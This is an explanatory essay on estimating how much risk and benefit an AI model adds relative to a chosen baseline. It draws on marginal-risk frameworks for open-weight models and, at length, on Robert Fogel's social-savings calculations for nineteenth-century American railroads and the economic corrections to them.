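# Estimating how much risk and benefit an AI system adds: social savings, uplift studies and the choice of baseline

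## What it means to ask how much an AI system adds

The risk an AI system adds is the harm that occurs with the system available minus the harm that would have occurred without it. The benefit it adds is the corresponding difference in benefits. Studying the system alone is not enough to estimate either figure, because both depend on what people would have used instead, such as an internet search, a paid expert or an older AI model. Large AI developers already use such estimates when they decide whether to develop and release a model, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of their safety policies. Economic historians have made similar estimates for the railroad since the 1960s.

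Suppose a company has just finished a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code on request. It is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at the time. How much more harm and good is there in the world because this model exists?

This example uses invented numbers for one harm and one benefit. Each year 1,000 people try to defraud small firms by email, and another 1,000 appeal against an insurer that has wrongly refused their claim. With the new model's help, 120 of the frauds and 600 of the appeals succeed. The table shows how the same people would have fared with other help or with none.

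| Help available instead of the new model | Successful frauds | Frauds the new model adds | Successful appeals | Appeals the new model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 110 | 100 | 500 |
| A search engine | 50 | 70 | 300 | 300 |
| A hired expert | 100 | 20 | 700 | −100 |
| A model anyone can download | 110 | 10 | 550 | 50 |

The same model adds 110 frauds a year if the alternative is no tool, but 10 if the alternative is a downloadable model. Mixing the rows, by using one baseline for appeals and another for frauds, is even more misleading. An enthusiast who measures appeals against having no tool, and frauds against the downloadable model, gets fifty extra appeals for each extra fraud, while a critic who does the reverse gets fewer than one extra appeal for every two extra frauds.

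In the hired expert's row, the model appears to reduce the number of successful appeals by a hundred, because in this example a good lawyer wins more often than the model. But lawyers are expensive and most of these claimants would never hire one, so the model contributes here by lowering the cost of an appeal, which a count of successes leaves out. Experts are also unlikely to help with fraud, since most would refuse and some would report the request to the police.

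Each row is a *baseline*, a stated alternative with which an assessor compares the system. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the system, and it need not match any single row. If the company withheld its model, perhaps 600 of the would-be fraudsters would download another one, 300 would use a search engine and 100 would give up. At the success rates in the table, they would commit 66 + 15 + 0 = 81 frauds, so the new model adds 39. A person's *next-best alternative* is what they would turn to without the model, and it varies with money, skill and scruples. An assessor can pick a baseline but has to guess at the counterfactual, and a good baseline for measuring the difference the model makes is one close to the counterfactual.

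### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

The *absolute risk* in the example is 120 frauds a year, the total with the model present. The *marginal risk* is the risk with the model minus the risk in the stated baseline, so it is 110, 70, 20 or 10 frauds a year, depending on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, draws the same distinction. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a rougher test, in which a model with heightened marginal risk is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. The result of that test depends on what counts as an existing tool. Some developers compare a new model with a world that has no modern AI, others with a world that already has the riskiest models on the market, and their policies do not consistently specify which.

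*Uplift* is the change in what a person can do because of access to an AI system. Assessors express it as a difference or a ratio. If a fraudster's chance of success is 5% with a search engine and 12% with the new model, the uplift is 7 percentage points, or a factor of 2.4. To estimate marginal risk, which applies to a whole society rather than one person, assessors also need to know at least how many people try and how much harm each success does.

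Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, mostly because the number of people who try and the average harm of a success cancel when two risks are compared as a ratio. If N is the number of people who try, p is the chance that one of them succeeds, and H is the average harm of a success, then the absolute risk is N × p₁ × H with the model and N × p₀ × H in the baseline. Dividing the first by the second leaves p₁/p₀. A researcher can estimate that ratio by giving some volunteers the model and others a search engine, without knowing how many fraudsters there are or what they steal. Consistent with this, Williams and colleagues argue that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and have little evidence about them, but that comparisons can still mean something when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

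The advantage is limited. Marginal risk as a *difference*, N × (p₁ − p₀) × H, still depends on the unknowns N and H, so expressing it in dollars or lives requires estimating both. They cancel in the ratio only if they are the same with and without the model. If easy fraud tempts people who would never have tried it by hand, N goes up, and the ratio from the trial is too low.

The total risk can be large even when the marginal risk is small. With the new model there are 120 frauds, 10 more than with the downloadable model alone. A police force planning its staffing needs to know the total, while the company deciding whether to release the model has more use for the increase, provided that the fraudsters would otherwise have used the downloadable model.

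### Open-weight models and safeguards

The last row of the table exists because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer may keep the training data and code private. It may also attach a licence that forbids misuse, but such a licence is hard to enforce. The developer cannot recall copies people already have and, by default, does not see what they do with them.

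A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can apply *safeguards* such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. An estimate of what the model adds should account for them, because the relevant p₁ is the success rate of people who use the model with its safeguards on. Safeguards can fail, however. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when given ten attempts. It also puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A baseline that includes downloadable models therefore rises as those models improve, and a closed model that adds a great deal at its release may add little compared with the open-weight models available a year later.

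### Railroads and open models

Two groups of researchers with little in common have worked on which alternative to subtract when measuring what a technology adds. The older work began with Robert Fogel, an American economic historian who presented his idea at a meeting at Purdue University in December 1960 and published it in 1962. Historians of the time thought it obvious that American growth had depended on the railroad, because it had spread so fast across such a large country. Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013) recounts that Fogel asked what Americans would have used instead. Much of the United States is flat and has rivers, so he worked out which canals they would have built without railroads and what transport would then have cost. He found a gain from the railroad of a few per cent of output per head by 1890, far less than his colleagues had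 supposed. Many of them disliked the method as much as the answer, because a network of canals that nobody had dug seemed to them close to science fiction.

Fogel's measure, the *social saving*, is the extra cost to society of getting exactly the same results without an innovation. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) gives the simplest case: if a million people get something for $8 that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. An AI model's number of users doesn't measure how much it adds, because people switching to a product shows only that it had some advantage over the old one, not how large that advantage was.

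*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the central text on marginal risk in AI. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others build applications on.) The idea of marginal risk is older than the paper. Williams and colleagues mention a principle of European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Kapoor and colleagues contributed a six-step procedure to the debate over open models, which they adapted from computer security and which covers one kind of misuse at a time.

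1. Threat identification: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this misuse there is without open models.
3. Existing defences: establish what already stands in the way, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: find out what open models add, given the existing risk and defences. A model that repeats the biology on Wikipedia adds nothing, and a filter that stops phishing emails may stop them whether a person or a machine wrote them.
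5. Ease of defending against new risks: consider how defenders will adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the conclusion takes for granted, for instance about how fast models will improve.

The fifth step has no equivalent in the fraud table, which assumes that the firms and their banks do not adapt while the fraudsters change tools.

Kapoor and colleagues thought much of the disagreement over open models came from unstated comparisons. For example, one researcher may observe that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens and another that the same information is on the internet, and both are right. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against the six steps, they found six incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but none of them, on its own, showed that open models had raised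 the risk to society.

Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their own two trial runs. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photo-editing software had existed for decades, but an open image model adapted to a particular victim lets people with no skill make such images, and it can run on a phone. The judgement about software flaws applied to the models of early 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences did.

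They also noted that the framework has no way to weigh the marginal benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and that it ignores what society loses when a developer does not release a model. Social savings measure that kind of loss.

### Social savings as an analogy

Applying social savings to AI risk requires an analogy in which the old price of freight corresponds to the difficulty of committing a harm with older tools, the new price to the difficulty with the model, and the tons shipped to the number of attempts. Some of the method carries over well, especially the practice of specifying the alternative and estimating how difficult the harm would be with it. But most harms, unlike freight, have no market price. A shipper's savings also make society better off, whereas a fraudster's savings come at other people's expense.

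A social saving holds the quantity fixed at its level after the innovation. This overstates a benefit, because at the old price people would have bought less and gone without only the purchases they valued least. It understates an added harm if fewer people would have attempted it without the innovation. For example, if only 700 people would have attempted fraud with a search engine, the baseline falls from 50 frauds to 35, and the new model adds 85 frauds rather than the 70 in the table.

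Searches of the web, preprints and news in December 2026 found no published work that applies social savings to AI risk by name. The closest work, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), measures benefits. It divides the cost of one attempt at a problem by the chance that the attempt succeeds, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer. It then finds the lowest such cost among all existing models and a human expert, and defines a new model's gain as the amount by which it lowers that minimum. On problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, a correct answer cost $15.33 on average for someone who could choose between an expert and the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. With OpenAI's o1 in place of the small model it cost $2.85, and with o3-mini, also from OpenAI, it cost $2.03. These models are now old, but they show the same pattern as the fraud table, since o3-mini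 saves about $13 a problem compared with the small model and 82 cents compared with o1.

Multiplying the saving per problem by the number of problems people solve gives a social saving, but this again assumes that they would have solved the same number without the AI system. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, imagines spending five minutes a day with a chatbot on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. This appears to double the working day, but the real gain is much smaller because Cunningham would not otherwise have spent the eight hours on reviews.

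Other work comes close in name or subject. Leunig notes that Bayoumi and Haacker described a 2002 study of information technology as social savings but calculated consumer surplus, the value buyers get above the price they pay. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, also estimates consumer surplus, based on how much Americans would accept to go a month without chatbots. Its baseline is having no chatbot, so it measures the value of chatbots as a class rather than of any one model. In *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) compares AI with steam and electricity, but the subject is productivity. The journalist Derek Thompson likens AI to the transcontinental railroads in both the size of the investment and how deeply it is changing America. Fogel set out to test claims of the second kind.

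### The order of the task

To estimate how much a real model adds, an assessor first decides which difference to compute and which quantities to hold fixed. The assessor then chooses a baseline and explains why people would fall back on it. The next step is to measure uplift, usually in a trial that gives some people the model and others the alternative. To convert uplift into expected harm or expected value, the assessor must again account for how many people try and the scale of what they do. The assessor then adds up the contributions of many models, because comparing a model only with its predecessor misses the total. If ten successive models each add 10 frauds a year over the one before, together they add 100 a year. The last step is to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Before deciding, the assessor can redo the calculation with a different row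 of the table to see whether the decision would change.

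## Computing a social saving: the American railroads

The formula for Fogel's measure is:

social saving = (unit cost without the innovation − unit cost with it) × quantity used with the innovation

For freight, the unit is usually a ton-mile, one ton carried one mile. The unit cost without the innovation is what a ton-mile would cost by the next-best alternative. Old records rarely contain costs, so economic historians use prices instead. Leunig points out that this assumes competitive markets, because a fall in price without a fall in cost only moves money from sellers to buyers. Economic historians usually express the social saving as a share of national income, here gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year. Nineteenth-century legislators made similar calculations, before the method had a name, when they decided whether to subsidise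 canals and railroads, as Fogel recalled in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979).

*A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (Fogel, 1962) gives an example in which a Chicago merchant earns nine cents on each bushel of wheat and pays the same to ship it by boat or by train. Then the train becomes two cents a bushel cheaper. Switching to the train raises the merchant's profit by 22%, from nine cents to eleven, so every merchant in Chicago has a strong reason to switch, and the boats lose all their wheat traffic. About 165 million bushels went east in 1890, so the social saving is $0.02 × 165 million = $3.3 million, or about 0.03% of that year's American GNP of about $12 billion.

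The wheat example shows that one form of transport can completely displace another with only a tiny advantage. Historians before Fogel had nevertheless cited the shift of freight from the waterways to the railroads as evidence of the railroads' importance. In the early 1850s American boats carried six times as much freight as the railroads, and by 1889 the railroads carried five times as much as the boats. The economist Stanley Lebergott went further than the wheat example, arguing that if boats and trains both survived in competition, neither can have been cheaper than the other, so the saving must be zero. That would follow only if the two were perfect substitutes, and they were not, because boats could not run on frozen canals.

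### Long-haul farm freight

Fogel began with farm products that travelled long distances in 1890, from Midwestern market cities such as Chicago and St. Louis to about ninety cities in the East and South. He counted only wheat, corn, beef and pork, which he thought made up at least nine tenths of this trade. Boats were a realistic alternative to trains, since all the Midwestern market cities lay on navigable water, as did 32 of the 43 most important receiving cities.

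Shipping by water was cheaper per mile than shipping by rail. Wheat from Chicago to New York, for example, cost 0.14 cents per ton-mile by water and 0.52 cents by rail. But water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles in a sample of thirty routes, compared with 926 miles by rail. Multiplying rates by distances gave Fogel a social saving of minus $38 million, which would mean that shippers could have saved money by using boats instead of trains. The water rates left out several costs, so he estimated each of them.

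| Item | Millions of dollars, 1890 |
|---|---|
| Freight charges alone | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the water | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Holding larger stocks because boats were slow and waterways froze | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Public spending on waterways that tolls did not recover | 18 |
| Social saving | 70 |

The $48 million for larger stocks is Fogel's estimate of what merchants would have spent each year to keep more food in eastern warehouses. He argued that the extra stock could have made up for boats being slow and unable to run for about five months of the year, which had seemed a decisive objection to them. He assumed that boats took a month longer than trains, added the five closed months, and concluded that the eastern cities would have needed an extra half-year's supply, worth about $297 million. Tying up that much money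 at 6% interest would have cost about $18 million a year, and he put storage at another $30 million.

The total of $70 million is 0.6% of GNP. Fogel rounded it to "about 1 per cent" in 1962, and his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, gives $73 million, or 0.6%. Both percentages appear in later work and describe essentially the same estimate. The estimate is rough. Fogel had planned to find the cheapest set of routes with and without railroads by linear programming, a mathematical method for minimising a cost under constraints. Davis notes in a review of the book that Fogel never solved the problem and relied on what he assumed the solution would be. However, errors in the rail rates could not have made the saving large. If the railroads had carried everything for free, the saving would have been $158 million, or 1.3% of GNP.

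The choice of alternative matters far more. Moving freight by wagon cost about 25 cents per ton-mile, compared with less than one cent by rail. Hauling the same wheat and corn 900 miles by wagon would have cost $2.86 billion more than by rail, and Fogel thought that including livestock and road upkeep would raise the figure to about $4 billion, more than a third of GNP. The saving is more than fifty times as large for the same freight in the same year. According to Leunig, Fogel also estimated that without canals, American railroads as a whole would have been worth about 30% or more of national income.

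However, the wagon figure is too large to be a believable loss, because it exceeds the entire income of American agriculture by 43%. Farmers would have stopped shipping long before they paid more to move a crop than it was worth. Holding the quantity shipped fixed causes little error when the alternative costs almost the same as the innovation, but it gives absurd results when the alternative costs over twenty-five times as much.

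### Short hauls and imaginary canals

Fogel met this problem again with short-haul freight, which was mostly the trip from the farm to the Midwestern market. Wagons really were the alternative for much of this trip, because many farms were close to a railroad but far from a river. He therefore made two estimates.

In the *alpha estimate*, every farm produces and ships exactly what it did in 1890, but the goods travel by wagon to the nearest waterway and then by boat. Fogel calculated the saving for a sample of counties in the North Atlantic states. The result was 2.5% of GNP, or 2.8% with indirect costs included.

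In the *beta estimate*, Fogel assumed that farmers would abandon land more than forty miles from a navigable waterway. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) retrace the calculation in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, a paper that shares its title with Fogel's book. The land beyond forty miles earned about $154 million a year in rent, which Fogel took as the most that society could lose if it went out of use. He then added as much as $94 million in extra transport costs for the farms within forty miles, for a total of $248 million, or 2.1% of GNP.

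The calculation so far assumes that Americans would have built nothing in place of the railroads. Fogel thought they would have dug more canals, and he planned these from detailed topographical maps, checking the gradients. He found routes for 37 canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that would have been worth building without railroads. He also supposed that Americans would have improved more country roads. Leunig treats these additions as part of the beta estimate, but Davis reports both estimates with and without them.

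| Short-haul farm freight, % of GNP | Alpha: every farm keeps shipping | Beta: remote land goes out of use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Direct and indirect costs | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| The same, with new canals and better roads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Including the canals and roads changes the estimate more than choosing between alpha and beta does. It also narrows the gap between alpha and beta, presumably because a country with more canals has less remote land to abandon.

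The result does not depend much on what the canals would have cost. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy*, Fogel calculated that doubling their construction cost would raise the saving on all farm freight, long-haul and short-haul, from 1.8% to 1.9% of GNP. How well the canals would have served farms is less certain. Using digital maps and a measure based on distance alone, Donaldson and Hornbeck found that the canals would have made up for 31% of the short-haul loss, close to Fogel's 30%. They then estimated how cheaply each county could trade with every other county, and how much that was worth to its farmland. By this measure, the canals would have made up for only 13% of the loss from removing the railroads. The 5,000 miles of canal would have been sparse compared with the dense railroad network, which brought cheap routes close to most farms.

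### What each total covers

Fogel scaled up his results for farm products to cover all freight, a step Leunig calls crude. Fogel concluded that railroads saved at most 4.7% of GNP in 1890, even on the alpha basis. This figure excludes passengers. Other writers give different totals for Fogel, mostly because they include different things.

| Figure, % of GNP | Freight included | How it is made up |
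|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Long-haul farm freight | $73 million |
| 1.8 | All farm freight, with new canals and better roads | 0.6 + 1.2 (alpha) |
| 2.7 | All farm freight, without new canals or better roads | 0.6 + 2.1 (beta) |
| At most 4.7 | All freight | Fogel's own extrapolation |
| 6 to 7 | Farm freight, multiplied by four | 4 × (0.6 + 1.0) to 4 × (0.6 + 1.2) |

The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001) uses the 1.8% for farm goods and rounds the total for all goods to at most 5%. Donaldson and Hornbeck use 2.7%, because their work is also about farming. The 6 to 7% comes from an obituary of Fogel, *In Memorium* (2013), by Costa, Goldin and Margo. According to a footnote, they added the long-haul and short-haul estimates and applied an unexplained "blow up factor of four". Fogel himself went from 1.8% to 4.7%, a factor of about 2.6.

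The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago compares a newer estimate, that GDP would have been 25% lower without the expanded rail network, with earlier estimates of 3.2% and 2.7%. The newer estimate covers the whole economy and includes gains outside transport. If the 2.7% is Fogel's, it covers only farm freight, so part of the gap comes from a difference in what the researchers measured.

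The claim that losing the railroads would have set America back by only three months needs the same care. In 1962 Fogel derived that delay from a saving of 1% of national income on long-haul farm freight. Davis gives about three months as the conclusion of the whole book. But at Fogel's conversion rate, a saving of 4.7% would mean a delay of a little over a year.

### Where the saving came from

Without railroads, boats would have covered most of the miles, but 85% of the alpha saving came from replacing wagons. Wagons were so expensive per mile that a short trip to the river could cost more than the long voyage that followed. At the 1890 rates, hauling a ton of wheat twenty miles by wagon cost about $5, while carrying it 1,574 miles by water cost a little over $2, before the extra costs in Fogel's list.

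Another economic historian, Albert Fishlow, published his own estimates of the railroads' social saving in 1965. He attributed only 8% of his total to the trunk lines, the main routes between large cities. These carried a large share of the traffic but tended to follow routes that already had good canals. The most valuable lines reached places where people had depended on wagons.

Fogel and Fishlow agreed on the method but reached different estimates of the social saving for 1890. Fogel's was below 5% of GNP and Fishlow's was about twice that, a difference of some $600 million. Leunig regards both as careful and attributes the gap mainly to how they handled the data, especially the cost of transport without railroads. Since two careful researchers differed by a factor of two on a well-documented industry, a single estimate of this kind should carry a margin of error at least that wide.

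### Other countries

If the alternative determines the saving, railroads should have been worth more in countries with poor waterways. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, concludes from estimates for several countries that the gains were often small where water transport was already developed and typically large where the alternative was a road. Leunig's survey gives these figures, all calculated assuming that the quantity of transport stays fixed.

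| Country | Year | Social saving, % of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (freight) | 1865 | 4.1 |
| United States (freight) | 1890 | at most 4.7 |
| Spain | 1878 | 7.5 |
| Spain | 1912 | 11 |
| Mexico | 1910 | about 20–40 |
| Brazil | 1913 | about 20–40 |
| Russia | 1907 | 4.6 |
| Colombia | 1924 | 4.8 |
| China | 1933 | 0.5 |

The figures for Britain and the United States, which had good waterways, and for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, fit the explanation well. Those for Russia, Colombia and China fit less easily. Leunig suggests several possible reasons, including that these countries had built too few railroads, ran them badly or traded little internally. They may also have had better rivers and coasts than one would guess, or flatter land that made wagons cheaper. Because a social saving is expressed as a share of national income, a country with hardly any track will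 have a small one even if each mile is extremely useful. Leunig would like researchers to report the saving per mile of track as well, which would distinguish countries with little track from countries whose track was of little use.

He also warns against reading the table as a ranking. Different people made the estimates, for different years and at different stages of railroad building, and almost none of these people set out to compare countries. Spain's figure rose by nearly half in 34 years. For Brazil, the economic historian William Summerhill used two defensible figures for the cost of freight without railroads, and one gave half the saving of the other. Comparisons between technologies have similar problems. One study puts the saving from the steam engine at 0.2% of British GDP in 1800, and another puts the saving from turnpikes, or toll roads, at 1.65% of national income in 1815.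 Steam engines were still rare in 1800, so these figures don't show that toll roads mattered eight times as much as steam.

Gerben Bakker's study of cinema allows a fairer comparison because it estimates the social saving in three countries for the same year, 1938, with the same method and with live entertainment as the alternative. He found savings of 2.3% of GDP in the United States, 1.37% in France and 0.32% in Britain. Live shows were much cheaper in Britain than in America, so films saved the British less. In France relative prices were close to the American ones, but audiences were more attached to live shows. Leunig attributes this to most films being in English, which made them a worse substitute for French theatre.

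### An upper bound

Fogel wanted to test the claim that railroads were indispensable. The economist W. W. Rostow had called them "decisive" in starting America's self-sustained growth, and others thought that the West could hardly have been settled without them. For this test, Fogel needed only an *upper bound* on the railroads' value, a figure that was certainly too high, rather than an exact estimate. If even that figure was small, the true value had to be smaller still.

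Where Fogel had to guess, he tried to favour the railroads. He assumed that the same long-distance shipments would have been made without railroads, although eastern farmers would have grown more of their own region's food. He kept water rates at their 1890 level, although busier canals might have used larger and cheaper boats. He assumed that boats took a month longer than trains, although the speeds he found suggested less than a week. He also chose a late year, 1890, because he expected the saving to have been no larger as a share of national income in earlier years. Railroads had been getting more efficient for decades, and long-distance farm freight had grown about as fast as national income.

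A small upper bound shows that the true value is small, but a large one, such as the wagon figure, doesn't show whether the true value is large or small. Leunig observes that anyone who wants the railroads' actual value should estimate consumer surplus, which accounts for people buying less transport when prices are higher.

For harms, the estimate is a lower bound rather than an upper bound, because holding the quantity fixed tends to understate them. It can therefore show that an AI model adds a great deal of fraud, but not that the model adds little.

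Whether 4.7% is small is partly a matter of taste, as Costa, Goldin and Margo acknowledge. Leunig compares it with the saving from Ford's production line, which cut the price of a Model T by $786 (in 1916 dollars) between 1909 and 1916. Ford sold 577,036 of the cars in 1916, so the social saving that year was about $453 million, or 1% of American GDP, from one company's way of making one car. By that standard the railroads were very valuable, though not the foundation of the whole economy.

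Fogel's figure is also an upper bound only if his remaining errors are small or overstate the saving, as his deliberate exaggerations do, and some probably understate it. The economists Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz, whose work the Minneapolis Fed describes, argue that water rates in 1890 were low partly because boats had to compete with trains. Dockworkers at transfer points such as New Orleans could charge high prices when cargo had no other route, and they earned two to three times as much as other freight handlers. Railroads weakened their bargaining power. Without railroads, shipping by water might have cost more than it did in 1890, which would make the saving larger than Fogel calculated. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that higher water rates could have increased the loss from removing the railroads by 22%.

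Even before that adjustment, their estimate of the loss is 3.4% of GNP, somewhat above the 2.7% that was supposed to be the ceiling for farm freight. This is still a small share of the economy, but a method based on the value of farmland could hardly have produced a large one, because by their accounting losing all the agricultural land in the United States would have cost only 5.35% of GNP a year. To find out whether railroads were indispensable, researchers would also have to study the industries that grew up around cheap transport.

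## Correcting a social saving for changed behaviour and knock-on effects

In the fifteen years after Fogel's book, other economists listed what his formula left out. Some omissions make a social saving larger than an innovation's true benefit and others make it smaller, so the size of each one matters.

### Buyers who would have bought less

Suppose a price falls from $2 to $1, and people now buy 100 units a year instead of 50. The social saving is $100, a dollar on each unit. But people did not think the last 50 units were worth buying at $2, so they gain less than a dollar on each of those, and almost nothing on some. Consumer surplus, which counts only what buyers gain, rises by about $69.

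That figure depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1%. Call it −η, and assume that it is the same at every price. Set the new price and the new quantity to 1, and let P be the old price divided by the new one. At any price p in between, people buy p^(−η) units. Adding up their gains as the price falls from P to 1 gives

gain in consumer surplus = ∫₁ᴾ p^(−η) dp = (P^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

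The social saving is the price fall times the new quantity, or P − 1. Dividing one by the other gives

consumer surplus / social saving = (P^(1−η) − 1) / ((1 − η)(P − 1))

At an elasticity of −1 this formula would divide zero by zero, but the integral of 1/p is ln P, so the ratio is ln P / (P − 1). Leunig calculates the −1 row of the table below, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| Elasticity | Price falls 2 to 1 | Price falls 5 to 1 | Price falls 10 to 1 |
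|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 83% | 62% | 48% |
| −1 | 69% | 40% | 26% |
| −2 | 50% | 20% | 10% |

An elasticity of zero is rare but possible. Californians, for example, have their cars' emissions tested as often as the law requires, whatever the test costs. By contrast, the economist James Foreman-Peck estimated that coach travel in England and Wales had cost at least eight times as much as rail travel did in 1865, with an elasticity of −1.3. Leunig finds that a social saving based on those figures would be 4.5 times the gain in consumer surplus. The correction is smaller when people already bought a lot of the product at the old price, because they get the full saving on those purchases.

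The economists Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton made this criticism of Fogel in 1972. They pointed out that multiplying the price fall by the final quantity assumes an elasticity of zero, while the evidence on American rail passengers supported about −1. Using that figure cut the social saving on passengers by 45%. Fogel accepted the point in 1979 and urged economists "to move from guesses about the relevant elasticities to estimation of them". He calculated that an elasticity of −1 would reduce his own estimate of the saving on farm freight by 28% and Fishlow's estimate for all freight by 48%.

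The same elasticity reduces Fishlow's figure more because his alternative was more expensive. By the formula, a 28% reduction implies that freight without railroads would have cost a little under twice as much, and Fishlow's 48% reduction implies over three times as much. So no single discount works for every study. Crafts suggests that the true elasticity for freight was probably about −0.5 and that, as a rule of thumb, the published savings are about twice as high as they should be. At that elasticity, the formula halves a saving only if the alternative costs nine times as much as the railroad. It reduces Fogel's saving on farm freight by about 15%.

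The formula also corrects the impossible $4 billion loss that Fogel calculated when he replaced long-distance trains with wagons. If wagons cost 25 times as much and the elasticity is −1, the ratio is 13%, which reduces the loss to about $540 million, or 4.5% of GNP. Farmers could have survived a loss of that size. It is still more than seven times the saving with boats as the alternative, so choosing the right baseline is necessary even after correcting for demand.

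### Prices, costs and crowded canals

Fogel compared prices, but society gains only from a fall in costs. McClelland (1968), in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, imagines a canal that charges 20 cents to carry a ton of wheat one mile, although carrying it adds only 5 cents to the canal's costs. If a railroad carried the wheat for 4 cents, and that was also its cost, the price gap would be 16 cents but the resources saved would be worth 1 cent. The other 15 cents had been going towards the canal's profits and fixed costs. A railroad that charges more than its costs has the opposite effect, because its markup narrows the price gap without changing the cost gap. McClelland complained that Fogel never showed that water rates equalled marginal cost, the cost of carrying one more ton.

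Fogel replied in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* with evidence that canal transport was not very profitable. State and private canals earned a net return of only 1.3% of their construction cost in 1889. In 1883 New York's state canals had 4,749 boats and almost as many owners, and according to a state report the owners were too disorganised to act as a monopoly. Fogel also calculated that if railroads had charged only their marginal cost, and shippers had responded by sending more, the saving on farm products would have risen from 1.78% to 1.93% of GNP.

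McClelland also objected that Fogel applied the water rates of 1890 to a much larger volume of freight than boats carried that year, which assumes that an extra ton-mile costs the same however busy the canals are. During the Civil War, merchants complained of overcrowding on the Erie Canal, and freight rates swung wildly. Fishlow answered that, in McClelland's own data, canal traffic doubled between 1859 and 1863 and freight rates ended almost where they started. A doubling is a rather weak test, though, because the loss of the railroads could have increased canal traffic by much more. Fogel's stronger reply was that more capacity would have been cheap relative to the whole economy. He calculated that even if the extra traffic had required 5,000 miles of new canals alongside the rivers, the social saving would have risen by only about 0.1% of GNP.

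Comparing prices also misses improvements in quality. Crafts notes that rail passengers often paid more than they would have paid for the older alternative, so a calculation from fares alone could show a negative saving. Passengers were paying for speed, so researchers add the value of the time saved. On this basis, Boyd and Walton put the saving from American passenger rail at 2.6% of GNP in 1890, in addition to Fogel's figure for freight.

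### Benefits outside transport

Cheap transport raises the value of farmland and gives factories larger markets. These gains come from the savings on freight, so adding them to the social saving usually counts the same money twice. Crafts cites a proof that the benefits measured in transport equal the benefits to the whole economy if every other industry has perfect competition and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the output. Anyone who wants a larger figure has to show that one of these conditions fails.

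The economic historian Paul David argued in 1969 that returns to scale were not constant. If a factory's unit costs fall as it grows, then cheaper transport lets it sell more, which makes its goods cheaper to produce as well as to ship. David suggested that the benefits could be ten times the social saving. Leunig calls the argument correct in principle but notes that David named no industry in which this happened. Leunig offers mail order as a plausible example, since by 1897 Sears had a 786-page catalogue with perhaps 40,000 products, which would have been hard to deliver by canal.

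Known economies of scale are much too small for a tenfold effect. Economists describe them with a coefficient that is 1 for constant returns. At 1.2, an industry that loses 1% of its inputs loses about 1.2% of its output. Fogel cites estimates between 1.04 and 1.13 for American manufacturing in the 1950s, and the economist Edward Denison's judgement that 1.2 was about the highest figure most economists would believe. If farming had given up the $214 million of resources that Fogel thought the extra transport would have required, the lost output even at 1.2 would have been only about a fifth larger than with constant returns.

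Fogel also tested David's argument on Bessemer steel, the industry he thought fit it best. Large plants made this steel cheaply, and railroads bought it for their track. Without that demand, Americans might have had only the more expensive open-hearth steel from smaller firms. He put the extra loss at no more than $7 million, or 0.06% of GNP.

Other corrections are larger. Crafts reports that weak competition among businesses that use transport makes the usual estimate about 10% too low for Britain in the late 1990s. In some simulations, the gains from firms clustering raise the total benefit by as much as 50%. These are modern figures, and Leunig notes that a study of Britain in 1911 found only a small effect from clustering, again because the canals were already good.

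### Market access

Economists could look for these wider benefits by comparing counties that got a railroad with counties that did not, but a new line also affects places it doesn't reach. It may take customers from a river port, or give a town two hundred miles away a new market. The difference between two counties could then be partly one county's gain and partly the other's loss.

Donaldson and Hornbeck deal with this by calculating each county's *market access*, a measure of how many people it can trade with and how cheaply. For county o, it is approximately

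market access of o = Σ (τ_od)^(−θ) × L_d

summed over every other county d. L_d is the population of d, and τ_od is the cost of a product delivered from o to d as a multiple of its cost at the origin. The exponent θ describes how quickly trade declines as shipping gets more expensive. Donaldson and Hornbeck's published estimate of θ is 8.22. If shipping adds 20% to the cost of goods, a city of 100,000 people counts as about 22,000, and if it adds 40%, the same city counts as about 6,000.

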